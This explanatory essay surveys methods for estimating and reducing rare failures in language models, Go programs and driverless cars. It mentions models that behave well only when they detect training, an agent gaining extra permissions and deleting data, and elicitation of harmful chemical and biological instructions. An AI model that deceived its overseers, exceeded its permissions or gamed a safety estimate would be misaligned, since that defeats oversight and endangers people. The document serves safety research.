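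A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), found that for the rarest targets, importance sampling over prompts often finds no triggering prompt and gives an estimate of zero. It also notes that uncorrelated parts of a network's state need not be independent, and that treating them as independent tends to make estimates for rare events too high.

### Lowering an estimate without finding a failure

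Wu and Hilton argue that a developer could train against such an estimate. If the estimate varies smoothly with the model's parameters, gradient descent can lower it. With importance sampling, this adds little to adversarial training, the established practice of searching for inputs that break a model and training on them. The estimate is zero until a sample fails, and the update then makes the model less likely to fail on the inputs that the search found.

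Extrapolation, by contrast, doesn't require any observed failures. Suppose the target token's score falls short of the highest score by 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the gap follows a bell curve, the probability of the token being triggered is about 3 in ten million, even though no sampled prompt has triggered it. Training can widen the average gap to 6, which lowers the estimate to about one in a billion.

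As an example of a failure that search could not find, Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a given code is computationally infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the output behaves like a random number.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use low probability estimation partly on models that behave well only when they detect that they are in training. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests building a distribution of inputs wide enough to give some probability to anything the model might meet in use. A catastrophe that is common in use might be extremely rare under that distribution, but a good estimator would still detect it.

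Training can lower the estimate without lowering the real probability. Suppose that in the bell-curve example one prompt in a million contains a phrase that always triggers the token. About 94% of samples of 65,536 prompts don't contain the phrase, so the bell curve usually describes only the harmless prompts. Training then lowers the estimate from 3 in ten million to one in a billion while the true rate stays at one in a million. An estimator therefore has to be more reliable for training than for measurement, because training favors any change that lowers the estimate, including changes that only make it less accurate.

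After the 2024 experiments the team moved to theory on simpler networks, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. In June 2026 a researcher at ARC described the current plan. Developers would track structure as it forms in the model's weights during training and use it to improve an estimator that works from the weights instead of from sampled behaviour. They would then train the model until its estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. Much of this doesn't exist yet. The team's best algorithm estimates the average output of simple networks, and its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over many settings of the weights. The team doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of learned structure and has hardly started on realistic inputs.

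### From a small test to mass use

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures across more queries than they could test. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the researchers forecast how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

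The method converts each probability P to a score, −ln(−ln P), and assumes that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it. Under this assumption, the exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

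In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes a single pass through the model. Forecasts of the worst case among 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low make the model look safer than it is.

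They also report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so a single forecast isn't very reliable. The method also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, but attackers adapt. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, and going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion would take a millionfold one.

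### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor estimate of the probability that a model gives the same instructions in any wording, but measuring that full probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling instead. Angell and colleagues used it, with a proposal that is the same model with a vector added to its internal activations to make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. They adjust three settings: the strength of the vector, the share of the original model's probabilities mixed in at every token, and the point in the response where the original model takes over. After that point every factor in the weight is exactly 1, as in the uncritical steps of the traffic simulations. Because the mixing happens at every token, it doesn't usefully cap the weight of a long response,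 as with the robot's 60 pushes.

A version of the cross-entropy method chooses the settings, and it needs harmful responses to learn from. The estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimated probability of a harmful answer depended heavily on the wording of the question. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts. The smallest estimates are hard to check, since 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm a probability of one in a million.

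Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went much further into the tail. Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly changed weights, which they build in steps:

1. Draw 128 responses from the copy, which starts out identical to the original.
2. Score them with a surrogate, a smooth measure that tends to rise as the event gets closer. For the event "the word *Sorceress* appears", it is the average log-probability of that word over all positions.
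3. Change the copy's weights to raise the surrogate, minus a penalty for departing from the original model's token probabilities.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the effective sample size is too low, and relax it otherwise.
5. After 300 steps, freeze the copy, draw new responses, and multiply each by its importance weight.

The surrogate only guides the search, and a separate yes-or-no test decides whether the event occurred. The copy therefore starts improving before any response shows the event, whereas the method of Angell and colleagues needs examples of the event from the start.

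Yang and colleagues tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in ten million of appearing in a 50-token text, their method needed about 1,100 responses for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy takes 38,400 responses, but even counting that training, the method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling.

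The method did less well on more complicated events. The saving was at most 35-fold when three words had to appear in a given order and at most 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For a three-word event that occurs once in 400 responses, the method used about 59 times more computation than plain sampling, because training the copy takes far more computation than sampling until the event occurs.

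The cross-entropy method, tried mainly in its unweighted search form, gave no gain over plain sampling on the 50-token texts. The weighted form either didn't make the event common enough or narrowed to a few ways of producing it.

### Under-coverage

A copy can make the event common and still give a bad estimate. If the event occurs in a share r of the copy's responses, the squared relative error of an estimate from N responses is

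(1/N) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

where D is zero if the copy amplifies every way of producing the event by the same factor, and grows as the amplification becomes uneven. With r = 1/2 and D = 0, 100 responses give 10% accuracy. Yang and colleagues call it under-coverage when the copy gives some way of producing the event too little probability compared with the original model, as with the robot's falls to the left.

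D is hard to penalise directly because its largest terms come from the neglected responses. A batch of 128 usually misses these, so the estimate of D is small when D is large. Their penalty instead measures how much extra probability the copy gives to the responses it produces, which a batch can estimate well. This stops the copy from concentrating on a few responses, though it can't recover a kind of response that the surrogate ignores.

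It is therefore better for the surrogate to be too broad than too narrow. For the event that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate for the delete command alone. It would also reward attempts that fail for lack of permission, but those only waste samples. A surrogate that rewarded only one way of deleting files could leave the others undersampled.

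The tests don't show how well this works for such an agent. They measure how often a particular word appears, because a shortcut gives the true probability of that event. Adding up the word's probability at each position in ordinary responses, until the word first appears, gives an accurate figure even if the word appears in none of them. No such shortcut exists for a failure that someone has to recognise from the whole response.

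*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) samples only from the original model, not a biased copy, and devotes more of its budget to continuing the partial outputs that look most likely to lead to the event.

### Training on the sampled failures

Wu and Hilton, Jones and colleagues, Angell and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues estimate or forecast the behaviour of a fixed model. Iterative Unalignment trains only the copy of the model that it samples from, so the original model is as likely to fail afterwards as before.

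Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, do train the model. Their method, RePULSe, addresses the curse of rarity in the usual reinforcement learning for language models, where a reward model scores responses drawn from the current model. RePULSe trains a second language model at the same time to produce bad responses, and aims it at the distribution

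σ(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(−βr(x))

where p is the current model, r(x) is the reward and β sets the emphasis on bad responses. Importance weights σ/q correct for the gap between the second model and this target. They don't restore the original frequencies, as the weights in the telecom network did, because the aim is to give bad responses extra influence. Each update combines the ordinary reinforcement learning step with one that lowers the probability of the weighted bad responses.

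This second step of RePULSe in effect lowers the probability of failure, P, without computing it. The gradient of log P equals the average gradient of log p(x) over failing responses, sampled in proportion to p(x), so lowering the probability of sampled failures is gradient descent on log P. The logarithm matters because the gradient of P itself shrinks as failures get rarer. With the softer target σ, the step lowers the logarithm of the average of e^(−βr), which bad responses dominate.

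In a toy experiment, a small model completed "This man is a" with two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe lowered it much further, with almost the same average reward as ordinary reinforcement learning.

They then trained models of 135 million and about a billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, with responses of up to 20 and 100 tokens. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. For the same number of samples, RePULSe made half as many model updates as ordinary training, yet it gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad responses when bad responses were rare. A version that drew its bad responses from the current model did worse, which is evidence that the second model helps. RePULSe also seemed to resist an automated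 attack better, but that test used only ten prompts.

These results don't cover one-in-a-million failures. Zhao and colleagues tested each run of the smaller model on 50,000 responses, which would contain such a failure about 5% of the time. The advantage also depended on training almost to convergence. With a weaker penalty for departing from the original model, ordinary training with twice as many updates did much better. They expect the second model to have more trouble learning when the first is already safe, because it then has few bad responses to learn from. A surrogate like the one in Iterative Unalignment might help, since it gives a signal before the first failure, but they didn't test one.

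## Go programs and driverless cars facing failures absent from training

A language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, so sampling from a better proposal can in principle find any response that an earlier search missed. A driving simulator, however, produces only the objects, weather and behaviour that its programmers built into it. Better sampling can't find a hazard they left out, which might be a mattress sliding off a truck.

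A hazard can therefore be missing from training for two reasons. In a proposal gap, the simulator can produce the hazard but the trainer's proposal almost never draws it, as with the robot's falls to the left. Better sampling can close this gap. In a simulator gap, the simulator gives the hazard zero probability, so its importance weight p/q is zero for any proposal q and reweighting can't help.

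Suppose a car crashes three times per million trips on real roads, and one of those three crashes involves something the simulator lacks. With a perfect proposal distribution, the trainer can estimate the simulator's crash rate of two per million as accurately as they like, and training may bring that rate down to zero. The car will still crash about once per million real trips, unless what it learned from the simulated crashes also helps it avoid the missing kind.

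Simulators can also misrepresent how often conditions occur together. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating the Unseen* that driving simulators almost always vary physical conditions independently, so they can miss dangerous combinations such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility. Suppose heavy rain falls on 1% of trips, and each of these three conditions occurs on half of the rainy trips and on no others. All three then coincide on one trip in 800. A simulator that draws each condition independently at its correct frequency of 0.5% produces the combination on one trip in 8 million. Importance sampling can make the combination common in training, but the weights then reduce its influence to match the simulator's frequency, which is 10,000 times too low.

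The board game Go has no simulator gap, because its rules are exact and a computer can set up any legal position. Go programs have still had a serious proposal gap, and researchers have used thousands of days of computing time trying to close it.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches ahead from the current position. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move, and about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

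KataGo learns by playing against itself, so its training games rarely include positions that neither copy would steer toward.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because it started from random play, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions that searched more.

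The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing and ending the game too early. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with an added rule that stopped it from passing early.

Researchers trained a new adversary against the patched version of KataGo, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones with a large ring, then captures the ring. The unpatched KataGo plays far above human strength with 4,096 search visits per move, but it lost 97% of games to this adversary at that setting. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary itself loses to amateurs.

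KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of each game, and the estimate often fell only one move before it lost the ring. Its uncertainty therefore gave no useful warning. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains the error. Players judge whether a group can survive partly by its "eyes", enclosed empty points that the opponent can't fill. A rule of thumb based on the four corners around an eye usually distinguishes real eyes from false ones, but it fails for a group that loops back on itself. Wu thinks such loops were probably present in KataGo's training games but very rare, so the network applied what it had learned from ordinary groups.

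### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of self-play games to start from positions where the ring attack was already under way. This oversamples those initial states without correcting for it, which shouldn't distort the choice of best move because both players see the whole board.

The defence worked against the adversary it was built for, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings of stones, but in a slightly different way.

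In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. The table includes the earlier results for comparison. Its last column gives the computing power used to train each adversary as a share of that used to train its victim. Wang and colleagues estimated the first adversary's share at 14%, and the later estimate is 10%.

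| Defence | Adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, 5 months | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Attack positions, 1 year | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Attack positions, 1 year | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, 1 year | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
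| Attack positions, 1.4 years | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, 1.4 years | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | New adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and from the latest ring attack to the training games. The next ring adversary took less compute to train than the previous one and won more often. Wang and colleagues had thought that much more of this training might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute,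 but these results show no sign of that.

In the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With modest search, it beat every earlier adversary almost every time. It therefore avoided the seesaw problem seen in self-driving cars, probably because its training data still included games from all earlier rounds.

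The researchers then trained a new adversary that had not taken part in those rounds. It found another kind of ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Its 5% share of compute understates how much the attack required, because the total includes all of KataGo's original training. The new adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of the roughly 6,600 used for the nine rounds. The defence also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go, and the undefended network won 66% of games against the defended one at 4,096 visits each.

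The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, whereas a transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained the transformer to about the level of top human players. The original ring adversary had not trained against it but still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and after further training it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That adversary used more than four times as much compute as the transformer, but only because the transformer had trained for just 563 GPU-days.

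These ring attacks look much alike to a human player. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can stop them almost every time by capturing the small group inside before the ring is captured. The networks learned to handle the variants they saw but failed on others, as in the experiment on ten critical regions. Wu lists the details that can vary, including the size of the ring, the number of empty points next to each group and the number of groups in the fight. The network may fail on any new combination of these.

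In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them, so varied failures were the limiting factor. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for faster ways to generate such failures and using training methods that keep a population of opponents.

### Since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining the two designs reduced the ring adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, that adversary had learned to beat KataGo, and one trained against the hybrid might succeed more often.

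In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. KataGo's training site reports that self-play has since begun moving to transformers, starting in August 2026, and that they are stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. It reports no tests against newly trained adversaries. The 2024 transformer lost to a retrained ring attack, so greater strength alone is weak evidence that the problem is gone.

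### Hazards that nobody steers

An adversary is in effect a proposal distribution trained to find failures, with no importance weights. Its 97% win rate measures how reliably it can produce a failure, but gives almost no information about how often failures occur in ordinary play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. The failure rate in ordinary games must therefore have been tiny.

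Go overstates the danger that weather and roadworks pose to a driverless car because a Go opponent, unlike them, can search for weaknesses. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) measured this difference in small games by removing some of the legal moves available to agents trained by self-play. Letting an adversary choose which moves to remove had 2.2 times the effect of removing them at random in a poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. If this ratio keeps growing with complexity, tests with an adversary will give far worse results than ordinary experience in a setting as complicated as traffic.

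The poor generalisation in Go would matter even without an adversary. The networks had trained on ring positions but still misjudged rings of a slightly different shape. Similarly, a car could handle the road closures it trained on but misjudge one with an unusual layout. A large fleet, like a widely used language model, also encounters unusual conditions without anyone looking for them.

### Unseen levels in small games

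Earlier experiments had found dangerous failures in new situations without an opponent. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a fixed set of levels and gave them one attempt at each new level. Touching lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure.

The first game was a 5-by-5 grid with one lava square and one goal. Even after training on 1,000 levels, a standard agent sometimes walked into lava on new ones. The researchers tried averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks. They also tried a blocker, a classifier that rejects any action it predicts will end in lava, so the agent takes its next-best action instead. Both methods reduced catastrophes, but with more than 100 training levels, the agent with the blocker solved fewer levels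 than the standard agent, possibly because the blocker rejected too many safe moves.

Neither averaging nor majority voting among five agents helped significantly in the second game, CoinRun, where the agent jumps over lava to reach a coin. An agent that jumps badly can't change course in mid-air, so its fatal mistake comes several steps before the lava, not one step before as in the grid.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the five agents could predict a catastrophe, so that a human could step in. Disagreement between their value estimates improved these predictions most when the agents had trained on only 10 levels and the lava was one step away. It helped less with 25 levels, or when the agents had to predict ten steps ahead. A warning one step ahead is often too late in this game, because the agent is already in the air.

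The networks were tiny by current standards, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The test was also easy in one respect, since the new levels only rearranged dangers that the agents had already met. Disagreement would probably be a less reliable warning in Go, because several programs could easily agree on the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues report that people have used the ring attack, which exploits a weakness in KataGo, to beat other leading programs too (ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai).

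### A construction closure on Route 101

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A separate incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a viral video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic.

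The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo complied and also paused freeway rides outside California, but its cars kept running on city streets. The company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The DMV also found that the problem had continued after an earlier restriction and corrective steps, which followed similar incidents on May 18. Its stated reasons describe what the cars did but don't establish the technical cause. A car could enter a closure because its sensors missed the cones, because it misjudged where the closed lanes began, or because its planner ranked the closed lane above stopping on a freeway.

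They also don't show what Waymo had simulated beforehand. The cars might have trained on many closures and still failed on these, or the fault might have had nothing to do with training. So the incidents are not evidence of a proposal gap or a simulator gap.

Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action before the restriction ends. Driving without further incidents could be evidence of this, but for rare hazards it takes a great many miles.

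### How much uneventful driving proves

Suppose a hazard occurs at a constant rate r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without meeting it is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn = ln 20, or about 3. After n miles without an event, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most

r = 3/n

Li and colleagues put the US traffic death rate in 2023 at 1.26 per 100 million vehicle-miles. By the rule of three, an operator's driverless cars would need to go 3/(1.26 × 10⁻⁸), or about 238 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower.

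Even a car that is safer than average could easily fail this test. A car with half the average death rate has only a 22% chance of driving 238 million miles without a death, and a car with a tenth of the average rate has a 74% chance. A single death doesn't prove that the car is dangerous, but it raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the operator would need about 376 million miles in total to make the same claim.

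The same rule applies to encounters with a particular hazard. Suppose a car meets a freeway closure once every 1,000 miles. After 3 million freeway miles it has met about 3,000 closures, and if it handled all of them correctly, its failure rate is probably below one in 1,000 closures. After 10,000 miles it has met only about ten, and the upper bound on its failure rate is about 26% (the rule of three gives 30%, but it is less accurate for so few trials). Miles driven on city streets don't change either bound, because they include no freeway closures.

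Counting near misses gives results sooner than counting crashes, but Li and colleagues warn that the relation between the two changes with the setting and the definition of a near miss. Near misses are therefore better for ranking risks than for measuring them.

The rule assumes that future miles resemble the recorded ones. A software update can break this assumption by introducing new weaknesses, and so can an opponent who looks for weaknesses. If KataGo had won 10,000 ordinary games without losing a ring, the rule would put its rate of such losses below about 0.03% per game, but it would still have lost 97% of its games against the adversary.

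Simulated miles can bound only the rate of failure in the simulator. Li and colleagues criticise developers for usually reporting the total simulated distance instead of how many dangerous combinations it covered. Importance sampling shortened the simulated test on the two-lane highway by a factor of about 2,000, but it can help only with hazards that the simulator can produce. If a fifth of road deaths involve conditions that the simulator lacks, those deaths occur at a rate of about 0.25 per 100 million miles. Showing that a car has a lower rate would take about 1.2 billion real miles without such a death.
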